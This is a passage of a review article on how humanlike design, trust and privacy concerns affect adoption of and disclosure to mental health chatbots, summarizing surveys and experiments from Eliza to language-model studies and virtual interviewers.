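# Anthropomorphism and the privacy calculus in the adoption of mental health chatbots

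## Mental health chatbots, humanlike design and how adoption is studied

A mental health chatbot is a program that people write or speak to for help with low mood, anxiety, stress or loneliness. Some companies make apps for this purpose, but many people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT, which were not designed for counselling. Users of both kinds have to tell the program about themselves, often including things they keep from family and employers. Researchers in psychology, medicine and information systems therefore study two questions together. One is whether making a chatbot resemble a person leads people to trust it, confide in it and keep using it. The other is how people weigh the risk to their privacy against the help they hope for.

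### From scripted apps to general assistants

Eliza, a 1960s computer program, replied to typed messages in the style of a therapist asking questions. Users often credited it with human qualities, as Monteith, Glenn and colleagues (2025) note in their review *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*. Woebot, a consumer app, launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017. By 2020 other consumer apps included Wysa in English, Shim in Swedish and Karim in Arabic, which Prakash and Das (2020) list in *Intelligent Conversational Agents in Mental Healthcare Services*. Most of the apps drew on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy in which a person learns to notice a distressing thought, check it against the facts and try a different response.

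In a scripted app, writers and clinicians prepare the lines in advance, and the software picks the next one based on what the user typed or tapped. Someone who enters "I ruin everything" might get a prompt to find the exaggeration in the sentence and rewrite it. The company knows beforehand everything the app can display, but the conversation cannot go far from the script. Prakash and Das judged that talking to the apps of 2020 was much less rich than talking to a human therapist.

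General-purpose chatbots run on large language models, which generate each reply from patterns in a vast body of text, so users can raise any subject in their own words. These chatbots have taken over much of the role of purpose-built mental health apps. Woebot's maker announced in April 2025 that it would retire the app on 30 June, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Other purpose-built apps still exist, as do companion apps such as Replika. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, a survey of US adults, groups Replika with Woebot as products marketed for mental health support.

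*Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* reports a survey that asked Ash's former audience where they went for help after it left the market. Of the 157 who named general-purpose AI as one of their sources, 77% used it for advice or problem-solving and 55% to vent or feel heard. Only 37% used it for coping tools such as grounding or reframing a thought, which are the main techniques in scripted apps. Their main reasons for choosing it were instant access (78%) and cost (74%), while 19% cited privacy. The respondents had already shown an interest in AI support, so these percentages cannot be generalized to the public.

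### How many people use them

*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, November 2026) reported that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. The figure comes from a study by psychologists at Tel-Hai, who questioned 584 Israelis aged 18 to 70 through an online panel in November 2025, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью* (2026). All of them had used ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar system at least once in the previous year. The share was 29.3% overall and 47% among people in severe distress, counting anyone who had had even one such conversation.

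Distress predicted this use better than anything else the psychologists measured. The study's preprint, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, also reports that people who tend to avoid closeness with others were less likely to seek support from AI, even at the same level of distress.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, and one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support. Only about half of American adults use chatbots at all, so this is roughly a fifth of users. Use for emotional support falls with age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

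The health research organisation KFF (2026) worded the question differently when it surveyed 1,343 US adults about a week later. Sixteen per cent had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, including 28% of those under 30. But when KFF asked what people had done, only 9% of adults had talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion, close to Pew's one in ten. The rest had looked up symptoms or compared treatments, which requires much less disclosure.

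Other surveys give much higher figures. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* collects estimates of 24% to 47% for general adult samples. *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* gives about 37% for the United Kingdom and 28% for Australia, though it notes that robust epidemiological data do not yet exist. Much of the spread comes from how researchers recruit people and what they count as support. For example, *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cites two American surveys, one that found 48.7% in an online volunteer sample of adults who said they had a mental health condition, and another that found 19.2% in a nationally representative sample of adolescents and young adults from late 2025. The Pew and KFF figures deserve the most weight for the United States because both organisations drew samples meant to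 represent all adults.

### Humanlike design and anthropomorphism

Humanlike design means giving a chatbot features that resemble a person's. Anthropomorphism occurs when a user attributes feelings, intentions or a personality to the program. The two often occur together, but neither guarantees the other. People anthropomorphised Eliza even though it had no face or voice and a limited range of replies. A user can also look at an app with a first name and a smiling portrait and see it only as a menu.

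Designers have many cues to choose from, and they fall into three groups.

| Kind of cue | Examples |
|---|---|
| Identity | a human name, a portrait or cartoon avatar, a self-introduction, a stated personality |
| Verbal | wording that acknowledges the user's feelings, informal language, humour, calling the user by name, mention of earlier conversations |
| Nonverbal | emoji, a synthetic voice and its tone, a pause before the reply appears |

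Some humanlike features can mislead users. Monteith and colleagues report that companies may slow down a chatbot's replies so that they seem to come from someone who is thinking and typing. They also cite evidence that a trembling voice can increase users' empathy towards the program, while typing errors can make it seem less human. Most of the research they review comes from customer service, where a user who warms to a chatbot has little at stake. The review also notes that a chatbot's sympathy about a person's health may feel inauthentic.

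Experiments often give one group a chatbot with a name and warm wording and another group a plain one. This varies the design but doesn't show whether the first group anthropomorphised more, so careful researchers also measure that, usually by asking participants to rate how human the chatbot seemed. They may also ask about perceived empathy (the impression that the chatbot understands or cares) and social presence (the feeling of being with another social being). These ratings, too, measure the user's perceptions rather than the program's inner workings. In a scripted app, the designer sets the humanlike cues in each line. A general-purpose chatbot's warmth comes from its training and the company's instructions and can vary from one reply to the next, so researchers have less control over what each participant sees.

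### Two models of why people adopt technology

Much of the research on whether people will use mental health chatbots starts from the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989 to explain why office workers adopted some software and ignored the rest. In this model, people's intention to use a system depends mainly on how useful and how easy to use they expect it to be. Ease of use also has an indirect effect, because a system that takes little effort seems more useful.

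UTAUT2, the second version of the "unified theory of acceptance and use of technology", is a larger model of how consumers adopt technology. Viswanath Venkatesh, James Thong and Xin Xu published it in 2012. The first version dealt with employees, whose firms choose and pay for the software. Applied roughly to a mental health chatbot, the seven factors in UTAUT2 are usefulness (whether the person expects it to help), ease (whether it is easy to talk to), social influence (whether people who matter to them think they should use it), supporting conditions (whether they have the phone, connection and help they need), enjoyment (whether using it is pleasant), price (whether it is worth what it costs) and habit (whether they already turn to it without thinking).

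Neither model accounts for how human a chatbot seems or for privacy risk, so researchers add these factors. Prakash and Das analyzed Google Play reviews of two popular mental health chatbots and identified four themes: perceived benefits, perceived risk, trust and perceived anthropomorphism. They drew on UTAUT2, theories of trust and anthropomorphism, and the privacy calculus, the idea that people weigh the expected benefit of sharing information against the privacy risk. Reviews can show which considerations users raise but not how much each one matters, so researchers use survey models to estimate that.

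### How to read a survey model

To find out whether perceived empathy makes people more willing to use a chatbot, a research team writes several statements, such as "This chatbot would understand how I feel", and respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Together, the answers give a score for perceived empathy. Researchers call a quality they infer from several answers a construct. The team measures expected usefulness, privacy concern and intention to use in the same way, then draws arrows, or paths, from the constructs they regard as causes to the one they regard as the effect. Statistical software estimates a path coefficient, or β, for each path.

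In an invented example, perceived empathy predicts intention to use a chatbot with β = 0.30. This means that among people with the same expected usefulness and the same privacy concern, those who score one standard deviation higher on perceived empathy score, on average, 0.30 standard deviations higher on intention to use. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. If it is 1.2 points for empathy and 1.5 points for intention, a person who rates the chatbot's empathy 1.2 points higher tends to rate their own willingness to use it 0.45 points higher on a seven-point scale, a noticeable but modest difference.

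A negative β means that higher values of the predictor go with lower values of the outcome. If privacy concern had a path of −0.10 to intention, more worried people would be slightly less willing to use the chatbot. With 500 respondents, a coefficient of that size will usually be statistically significant, but significance indicates only that an association is unlikely to be zero, not that it is large. Some models also include a construct between the predictor and the outcome. If humanlikeness has a path of 0.40 to trust, and trust has a path of 0.50 to intention, the indirect path from humanlikeness to intention through trust is the product, 0.20.

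The researcher chooses which way the arrows point, and in most of these surveys each person answers everything in one sitting, so the data alone cannot establish which way the influence runs. In KFF's poll, 62% of people who had used AI for mental health advice trusted it at least a fair amount to give reliable information on the subject, against 16% of those who had not. Trust may have led people to use AI, or using it may have built trust. Some people may also have been disappointed by AI early on, given up and become sceptics. An experiment that randomly assigns people to different versions of a chatbot can establish the direction of influence for the features it varies. But participants have usually met the chatbot only minutes before and have less at stake than someone who opens an app for help at three in the morning.

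### Intention, disclosure and continued use

Studies of adoption measure different outcomes, and a result for one does not carry over to another. Intention to use is informative, but it is a forecast people make about themselves, often without having tried the chatbot. In Pew's survey, about seven in ten Americans who do not use chatbots said they were unlikely to start in the next twelve months, and only 5% thought it highly likely. When Venkatesh, Thong and Xu tested UTAUT2 on 1,512 users of mobile internet, the model accounted for 74% of the variation in intention and 52% of the variation in use, measured four months later.

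Self-disclosure is what a person tells the chatbot about themselves. Researchers measure its amount (how many words the person writes or how many questions they answer), its depth (facts alone, or feelings and beliefs as well) or its sensitivity. A person can use a chatbot often without disclosing much, for example by doing a breathing exercise every evening for a year, or can disclose a long-kept secret in a single session and never return.

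Continued use is the outcome that matters most for treatment, since a course of exercises does little for someone who stops after two. Prakash and Das write that some digital tools had matched therapists in clinical trials, but people still made relatively poor use of them and did not keep using them. Studies of loyal users cannot explain why others stop. For *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 270 adults in 29 countries who regularly used ChatGPT for support in April 2024. These users can describe in detail why they continue, but the sample leaves out people who tried it once and stopped.

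Privacy concern has an uncertain effect on chatbot use. Non-users surveyed by Pew put it among their main reasons for not using chatbots, behind lack of interest. In KFF's poll, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools, yet 41% of those who had used AI for their physical or mental health had uploaded such information. Of those who had uploaded it, 65% were concerned, though only a quarter were very concerned. Concerned users may have decided that the help is worth the risk, or a program that seems to understand them may keep the worry from affecting what they type.

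## The view that humanlike chatbots earn trust and get used

Many researchers and designers expect more humanlike mental health chatbots to do more good. They reason from human therapy, where clients who do not trust a counsellor hold back, ignore advice or stop coming. Clients' trust depends partly on the counsellor's manner, so a chatbot whose wording copies that manner should earn some of the same trust. Users who trust the chatbot should then follow its suggestions and keep using it, so a name and a warm tone could help the treatment work.

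### Social rules without belief

The idea goes back to experiments by Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University. Nass took rules that people follow with one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and often found that the rule still held. Nass (1992), in *Computers Are Social Actors*, reported that people gave more weight to praise for a computer when it came from a different computer, just as they discount a person's praise of themselves. Nass and colleagues later reported that people were polite to computers, giving a computer kinder ratings when they entered the ratings on that same machine. By then, Byron Reeves and Nass (1996) had concluded that people's dealings with computers, television and new media are "fundamentally social and natural".

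People do not have to think that a computer has feelings to respond to it socially. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argued that people apply social rules to computers out of habit, without asking whether the rules fit, and even extend gender stereotypes to them. On this account, telling users that a chatbot is only a program would not stop them from responding to it socially, because the habit does not depend on their being mistaken about what it is.

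### When people see a mind in a thing

In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three reasons why people attribute human qualities to some things and not others, and more at some times than at others. First, people know more about humans than about any other kind of agent, so they use that knowledge when something behaves in a roughly human way. Second, they want to explain and predict what is around them, and imagining an intention behind puzzling behaviour gives them an explanation. Third, they want company, so a person who lacks it is more inclined to find it in a pet, a god or a machine.

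People can come to see a chatbot as human because it writes fluently, its replies are hard to predict, and many people use it when they are alone. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites Epley's research for the link between loneliness and anthropomorphism. This link would make the people most likely to want emotional support also the most likely to see the chatbot as a person.

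Later researchers divided anthropomorphism in two to accommodate both theories. The University of Florida's *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies* defines mindful anthropomorphism as a considered belief that a thing has human characteristics. Mindless anthropomorphism is treating the thing in human terms without that belief, for example by finding it friendly. The same article describes earlier findings as mixed on which of the two drives people's social responses.

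### From a cue to the intention to use

The view can be tested when its holders state it as a chain of effects. Suppose two versions of an app open with the same mood check. One displays a scale from 1 to 10. The other introduces itself as Maya, asks how the night went and thanks the user for answering. The name and wording are cues that lead the user to anthropomorphise the app, which creates a feeling of social presence. That feeling reduces the distance and uncertainty people have with a stranger, so the user trusts the app more and therefore intends to keep using it.

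A humanlike cue may have a weak effect on intention to use a chatbot, even if each step between them is plausible. If each of the four links had a coefficient of 0.5, which is large for this kind of research, the effect would be only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06. Defenders of the view can answer that cues also work through shorter paths. A warm greeting might create social presence directly, or make users like the app and trust it for that reason.

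### An experiment on health care chatbots

Li, Luximon and Zhang (2023), in *The Influence of Anthropomorphic Cues on Patients’ Perceived Anthropomorphism*, tested much of this chain on triage chatbots, which Chinese medical apps use to ask about symptoms and direct patients to a suitable doctor. The chatbots were scripted and built for triage rather than mental health. The researchers made six versions by combining three appearances with two styles of wording. The chatbot had an animated cartoon face that smiled and winked, a still portrait, or no picture. In the humanlike wording it was called Xiaoling and used greetings, thanks and goodbyes, while in the machine-like wording it was called "service assistant" and used commands such as "start" and "quit".

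The participants were 103 adults, aged 30.5 on average, who had already used online medical consultations. Each watched videos of all six versions in random order, so differences between people could not account for differences between versions. Each video lasted about a minute and showed an imaginary patient with a mild complaint, such as a cough or a rash, exchanging five messages with the chatbot. Participants did not chat with it themselves, and the researchers had told them beforehand that it was a program.

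After each video, participants answered questions on seven-point scales. Four items measured mindful anthropomorphism (whether the chatbot seemed natural, humanlike, conscious and lifelike) and three measured mindless anthropomorphism (whether it was likable, sociable and friendly). Other items measured social presence, trust, privacy concern, satisfaction, and intentions to disclose information and continue using the chatbot.

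The chatbot's wording affected anthropomorphism more than its appearance did. Humanlike wording raised mindful anthropomorphism from 3.76 to 4.83 and mindless anthropomorphism from 4.57 to 5.60. Going from no picture to the animated face raised them by only about half a point, from 4.04 to 4.57 and from 4.85 to 5.39. Calculated from the test statistics, partial eta squared (the share of variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside) is about 0.35 for wording's effect on mindful anthropomorphism and 0.48 for its effect on mindless anthropomorphism, compared with about 0.11 and 0.19 for appearance. A still portrait made the chatbot seem friendlier when the wording was machine-like (4.52 against 4.20), but not when it was humanlike.

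Social presence followed the same pattern, though the paper's figures for it differ. The text reports a one-point advantage for humanlike wording (5.41 against 4.41), while the averages for the six versions imply an advantage of about 0.8.

The researchers then fitted a survey model to the answers to estimate the later links.

| Path in the model | β | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Mindless anthropomorphism to trust | 0.41 | yes |
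| Social presence to trust | 0.27 | yes |
| Mindful anthropomorphism to trust | 0.04 | no |
| Privacy concern to trust | −0.27 | yes |
| Social presence to privacy concern | −0.38 | yes |
| Mindful anthropomorphism to privacy concern | −0.11 | barely |
| Mindless anthropomorphism to privacy concern | 0.11 | no |
| Trust to intention to disclose | 0.68 | yes |
| Privacy concern to intention to disclose | −0.01 | no |
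| Trust to satisfaction | 0.82 | yes |
| Satisfaction to intention to continue | 0.74 | yes |
| Trust to intention to continue | 0.19 | yes |

Trust is strongly associated with the intention to keep using the chatbot, mostly through satisfaction. The direct path and the indirect path (0.82 × 0.74) add up to about 0.79. A person who scores one standard deviation higher on mindless anthropomorphism would therefore score about 0.32 standard deviations higher on the intention to continue, through trust. Believing that the chatbot was conscious or lifelike made almost no difference to trust. This fits Nass's account better than a version of the view that requires users to see the chatbot as a person.

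The experiment gives the chain limited support. It tested the effect of design only on anthropomorphism and social presence. The links from those two to trust and intention are correlations between answers that the same people gave one after another. The model also places anthropomorphism and social presence side by side, so the experiment did not test whether one leads to the other. The measure of mindless anthropomorphism includes "likable" and "friendly", words people also use for a well-designed form, and people tend to trust what they like. The result may therefore owe more to courtesy than to resemblance to a person.

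### Trust as the only route

If humanlike features increase use only by building trust, a humanlike chatbot that people don't trust should not be used more. Liu and Tao (2022), in *The roles of trust, personalization, loss of privacy, and anthropomorphism*, found this pattern in a survey of 769 people about AI-based "smart healthcare services", a broader category than chatbots. They added the four factors in the title to the technology acceptance model. Usefulness, personalization and trust each had a direct path to the intention to use, but anthropomorphism was related to intention only through trust.

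*Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025), a rapid review of 40 studies, quotes this result. Only four of the 40 studies dealt with anthropomorphism, and all four found that patients trust humanlike machines more. The review also reports Liu and Tao's finding that anthropomorphism mattered more for trust among women and younger adults. Loss of privacy likewise had no direct effect on intention and worked by lowering trust. In this model, a humanlike manner and worry about privacy both affect intention through trust, in opposite directions.

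Park, Chung and Lee (2024) found a similar pattern with a mental health chatbot. They assigned 385 US adults to a chatbot counsellor with either a human face or a robot face. The two versions were otherwise alike, and both changed expression to suit the conversation. In a five- to ten-minute session, participants clicked buttons to answer questions about their mental health, then received advice that a counsellor had prepared from public health guidance, such as eating balanced meals and staying in touch with others.

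Participants who saw the human face were more willing to follow the advice (5.69 versus 5.34 on a seven-point scale, a little under half a standard deviation). Feeling close to the chatbot and trusting it accounted for almost all of the 0.35-point difference, leaving a direct effect of 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Park and colleagues concluded that developers could use a human face to make people more willing to follow a chatbot's advice.

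This is the most direct support for the view in mental health, but the sample came from the general public, not from people seeking help, and 370 of the 385 participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The outcome was an intention to follow advice, not further use of the chatbot. Trust and this intention correlated at 0.80, so the two scales may partly measure the same favourable attitude, and a statistical test for an effect through trust would come out positive whether or not trust came first.

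Neither Li and colleagues nor Park and colleagues separated trust in the technology from trust in the provider. Li and colleagues' trust scale covered both whether the chatbot gave reliable information and whether it would keep its promises, though only the company can keep a promise about a patient's records.

### Warm replies from a language model

The chatbots in both of these experiments were scripted. Alessia Telari, Alessandro Gabbiadini and Paolo Riva extended the view to a language model in *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, which reports two experiments. Dolan (2026) describes them in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*.

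In the first experiment, 163 people in Italy chatted for eight minutes about anything they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot either relational (warm, empathetic and humanlike) or non-relational (factual, task-focused and unemotional). A third group used the model's default setting. The relational chatbot scored higher on almost every measure, including perceived empathy, closeness, satisfaction and apparent capacity to feel emotions. People who talked to it also reported a stronger sense of belonging. The default chatbot scored much like the factual one, so fluency alone did not produce the effect. Telari told Dolan that public chatbots have since become more relational, so today's defaults may no longer resemble the one in the experiment.

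The second experiment, with 158 people, tested topic and tone separately. The chatbot asked either small-talk questions or personal ones, adapted from an exercise psychologists use to create closeness between strangers, and replied in either the relational or the non-relational style. Tone had the larger effect. Personal questions increased closeness only indirectly. They led people to disclose more, which gave the chatbot more to respond to, and people felt closer to it when its responses seemed understanding and caring.

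In these experiments, users felt close to the chatbot because its replies to what they had just written made them feel understood, which a name or a face cannot do. But the experiments measured connection after one short text conversation, mostly among young adults. They do not establish whether people who feel connected also trust the program or return to it the next month.

### More conversation without more trust

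The largest experiment on that step produced evidence against the chain. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) first had 1,100 people in ten countries talk for about four minutes with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. On a rating scale, 75% scored the chatbot as conscious. When the researchers asked in an open question what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Participants wrote about the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%).

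The researchers tested these features in a second experiment with 2,400 people in six countries, varying the chatbot's design and its sociability separately. Design included a human name and emoji, informal language and varying reply speed, while sociability meant warmth, empathy and follow-up questions. Each raised ratings of humanlikeness by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and together they raised them by 0.39, almost exactly the sum of the two effects.

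People who used the most humanlike version sent more messages than those who used the plainest one, a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25). Part of this difference may come from the chatbot's longer replies, which invited longer answers.

Making the chatbot more humanlike did not increase trust overall. In a game with real stakes, participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, and the two groups entrusted practically the same amount (d = 0.002). The sample was large enough to rule out an average effect even as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Participants' ratings of their own trust did not rise overall either. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest this may be because people trust a system for what it can do, and the humanlike versions seemed no more competent or intelligent than the plain one.

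This evidence is strong because the researchers assigned people to designs at random, let them converse freely and measured trust by behaviour as well as by questionnaire. Humanlike design did increase use within the session, but the evidence undermines the claim that trust is the reason. However, the conversations covered everyday topics such as food. A person describing a panic attack has more reason to care whether the listener seems kind, and the researchers themselves warn that emotional support in a crisis could be different.

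A 2025 meta-analysis by Klein found that humanlike cues in text chatbots had a small positive effect on users' attitudes, feelings, trust and behaviour taken together (cited in Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026, *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*). The size of the effect varied with the kind of cue and the task.

### Can a chatbot be too humanlike?

The main objection to this view is that more resemblance is not always better. In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like a robot more as it becomes more humanlike, until it is almost human and they find it eerie. Their liking then drops, and recovers only at full resemblance. Mori called the drop the uncanny valley. One of his examples was a prosthetic hand that looks real but feels cold when shaken. A mental health chatbot could fail in a similar way if it expressed sorrow over a user's bereavement and then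 forgot the bereavement two messages later. Users' complaints that an app is creepy suggest that something similar happens.

Some experimental evidence suggests that humanlike design can put people off. Li and colleagues cite a study in which participants found a plain text chatbot less uncanny than one with a humanlike avatar and had a weaker bodily reaction to it. In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, Japanese participants who used the version with a humanlike design but no added warmth reported less trust and were less inclined to use AI again. The researchers suggest that these participants may have found the human touches inauthentic. Each group had only about 100 people per country, so this result is tentative and needs follow-up.

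There is much less evidence for a turning point where added resemblance starts to do harm. In *Chatbots as social companions*, Guingrich and Graziano (2023) looked for one by surveying 82 regular Replika users and 135 people who did not use companion apps. They asked how human the chatbot seemed and whether a relationship with it helped or harmed people's social lives. In both groups, those who found it more humanlike tended to judge it more beneficial, with correlations of 0.52 among users and 0.50 among non-users.

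That counts against the idea that people generally recoil from humanlike chatbots, but it cannot rule out an uncanny valley. On a scale from 1 to 7, users rated Replika's humanlikeness at 4.33 on average and non-users at 2.99, so few people considered it nearly human. The researchers also fitted straight lines, which cannot show a downturn at high levels of humanlikeness. And the users came from a Replika forum on Reddit, which people unsettled by the app would have had little reason to join.

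Guingrich and Graziano also asked how people would feel if the chatbot had emotions. Users were comfortable with the idea (5.46 out of 7), but non-users were not (3.05). Non-users were even more opposed to the chatbot becoming a living being (2.78). A person can therefore prefer a chatbot with a humanlike manner but dislike the idea that it has a mind. Advertising that hints at a mind may put off people who have never tried a mental health chatbot.

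The experiments on health chatbots could not have found a turning point, because they compared only a few designs, all well short of human. Li and colleagues' most humanlike face was a cartoon, and they say they limited how humanlike their designs were to avoid uncanny feelings.

Language models come much closer to human conversation, and with them, what people know about their partner seems to matter as much as how it behaves. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) reports two trials with 492 people in which AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when participants believed they were talking to a person. Labelling the AI as AI removed the advantage, even though its conversation was at least as good as a human's. Companies should tell users they are talking to a program, but doing so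 may keep them from getting the full effect of a humanlike manner, however well they design the chatbot.

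## The view that people confide in machines because machines do not judge

Researchers who expect humanlike chatbots to earn trust assume that people open up to a chatbot because it resembles a person. Others argue that people keep shameful things to themselves because a listener might think less of them, and that they confide in a chatbot because it cannot. If they are right, labeling a chatbot as a program should make users more open, even though the same label made people feel less close to it in the trials by Kleinert and colleagues.

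### Two kinds of stigma

*As Effective as You Perceive It* explains that psychologists divide the stigma of mental illness into two kinds. Anticipated stigma is the expectation that others would judge you or discriminate against you for having mental health difficulties. Self-stigma is the loss of self-worth people feel when they believe the stereotypes. The argument that machines do not judge works best for anticipated stigma. A woman who expects her doctor to think she is weak can confide in a chatbot without that worry, but switching to a chatbot does not help much if she believes she is weak.

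Patients describe anticipated stigma in interviews. In *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health*, a 26-year-old with mild anxiety said that people hold back in person because they think "maybe that person is judging". In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), an interview study of people with mental health disorders who use language models, one participant sometimes hesitated to type a thought that felt stupid, then remembered that "it's just AI". These are people's own explanations of why they open up, but researchers need a comparison to find out whether people reveal more to a machine.

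### Disclosure on computer forms

Psychiatrists were interviewing patients by computer in the 1970s and reported that the patients answered honestly. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) pooled 39 experiments from 1969 to 1994 that compared answers to similar questions given on a computer with answers given on paper or in a face-to-face interview. People disclosed more on the computer, by a third of a standard deviation on average (d = 0.33). The results varied far more than chance would produce, and the average fell to 0.21 without six outlying studies.

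The differences between the studies mostly fit the argument. The computer's advantage was 0.62 over a face-to-face interview but only 0.20 over a paper form. Since a paper form has no interviewer either, removing the interviewer probably mattered more than adding the computer. It was also larger for sensitive questions, such as those about mental health or crime, than for other questions (0.35 against 0.16), and larger for medical and psychiatric patients than for students or other adults.

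Weisband and Kiesler also listed a less comforting explanation, that a computer gives people "an illusion of privacy" and makes them careless. If so, disclosure should fall as people learn what computers do with their answers. The effect did shrink, from 0.63 in studies published up to 1982 to 0.44 in those from 1987 to 1991, and it shrank further after that. But students, who presumably knew computers better, did not show a smaller effect than other adults, and an earlier study had found that computer scientists disclosed even more than other people. Weisband and Kiesler could not determine the cause, but they warned that if this explanation was right, anyone who wanted sensitive information now had a cheap way to get it.

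They also described an experiment in which a computer "counselor" questioned people through a talking face on the screen or in plain text. People revealed less to the face. This is a problem for designers who want both a humanlike chatbot and candid users, because a face may remind users of the kind of listener they hoped to avoid.

### The virtual interviewer

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) separated the effect of a humanlike face from the effect of fearing a human listener. The researchers, at the University of Southern California, recruited 239 adults through the classified-advertising site Craigslist to talk with SimSensei, an animated interviewer that spoke aloud from a screen. It began with easy questions, like where the person came from, then asked about symptoms such as poor sleep, and finished with questions like what the person was most proud of. It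 nodded, asked follow-up questions and offered phrases like "I'm sorry to hear that". Its designers had prepared all of these lines in advance, so it was closer to Woebot than to ChatGPT.

The researchers told some participants that artificial intelligence ran the interviewer. They told others that it was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room could see and hear the participants. Both groups heard that nobody else would be in the room and that they would stay anonymous. In both groups, a hidden operator controlled the interviewer in some sessions and software controlled it in others.

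The researchers kept 154 participants, 77 in each group. They excluded 21 sessions in which the operator had found out what the participant believed, and everyone who afterwards gave the wrong answer about who had controlled the interviewer. By subtraction, they excluded about 64 people for wrong answers, more than a quarter of those recruited. This weakens the experiment, since random assignment makes groups comparable only if the people assigned stay in them. People who doubt what an experimenter tells them may also differ in how much they fear being judged. System failures and unfinished questionnaires reduced the sample for the fear measure to 134.

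After the interview, participants rated statements about whether they had been afraid that the interviewer would notice their shortcomings. These ratings gave a score for fear of negative evaluation. Another questionnaire measured impression management, the habit of describing oneself too favourably in order to look good.

| Average score | Told a computer was in control | Told a person was in control | p |
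|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of negative evaluation | 16.54 | 18.61 | 0.03 |
| Impression management | 56.29 | 59.76 | 0.05 |
| Rated usability of the system | 72.46 | 68.54 | 0.075 |

Participants who believed a computer controlled the interviewer reported less fear and did less to look good. There was no detectable difference in fear between those whose interviewer was actually controlled by a hidden operator (17.19) and those whose interviewer was run by software (17.95), although the software made more mistakes and people found it less usable. One participant who had heard that another person was involved complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

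The paper reports an effect on fear of d = 0.75, which would be fairly large but does not fit its other numbers. With two groups of about equal size, d is roughly 2 × √(F ÷ degrees of freedom). The paper reports F = 4.90 with 130 degrees of freedom, so d is about 0.39. The averages differ by 2.07 points, and the standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 5.4, which gives a similar d of about 0.38. The effect on fear was therefore modest, and close to the 0.37 that the paper reports for impression management.

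The paper also did not measure disclosure. Gratch and colleagues acknowledge that they had only participants' reports of their inclination to disclose. Later accounts went further. USC Today, the university's news service, reported that people were "more honest about their symptoms" when they believed no human observer was involved. But a person can feel less afraid in an interview and still leave out something important. An earlier experiment at the same institute provides some evidence on what people actually tell such interviewers. *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, by Kang and Gratch, found that socially anxious people told a virtual human more about themselves than they told a human interviewer.

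### Presence, belief and rapport

Gratch and colleagues argue that people answer questions less honestly when another person is in the room or when they believe someone is judging their answers as they come. Rapport, the feeling of ease and connection in a good conversation, helps them open up. Some survey interviewers stay in the room but ask people to write each answer on a sheet and seal it in an envelope, which removes the belief that the answers are being judged on the spot.

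| Setting | Person in the room | Belief that a person is judging | Rapport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face interview | yes | yes | yes |
| Form completed alone | no | no | no |
| Animated interviewer, participant told a person controls it | no | yes | yes |
| Animated interviewer, participant told a computer controls it | no | no | yes |

The experiment compared only the settings in the bottom two rows. Everyone saw the same interviewer, with the same face, nods and sympathetic phrases, so the result counts against a hidden human observer but not against humanlike design. Nobody met a plain interviewer or filled in a form instead. Experiments that introduce a text chatbot as a human vary yet another factor. For a mental health chatbot, the closest parallel to the colleague in the next room is an employee who might read the conversation.

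The main objection comes from Nass's work. If people apply social rules to computers out of habit, they may also try to impress them, and a more humanlike computer may trigger the habit more strongly. Gratch and colleagues take this objection seriously, citing a dissertation in which patients who used a virtual human over a long period became more concerned with giving socially acceptable answers, while those who used a text-based system became less concerned. Their own participants met the interviewer only once, whereas a person who talks to the same companion app every night for months may start to care about making a good impression on it.

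### What soldiers told the interviewer

Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, then counted what people disclosed. After a deployment, American service members fill in an official health form with three yes-or-no questions about symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD): unwanted memories or nightmares, avoiding reminders, and being constantly on guard. The answers go into their military record, and many fear they will lose postings or a security clearance if they admit to symptoms.

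Members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan answered the three questions on the official form, on an anonymous computer version, and in conversation with the virtual interviewer. Technical failures reduced the sample from 29 volunteers to 24. Two coders, who did not know the purpose of each recording, classified the spoken answers as yes or no and agreed every time. A larger study then compared the anonymous form with the interviewer among 126 serving and former members of the military, using the same wording for both.

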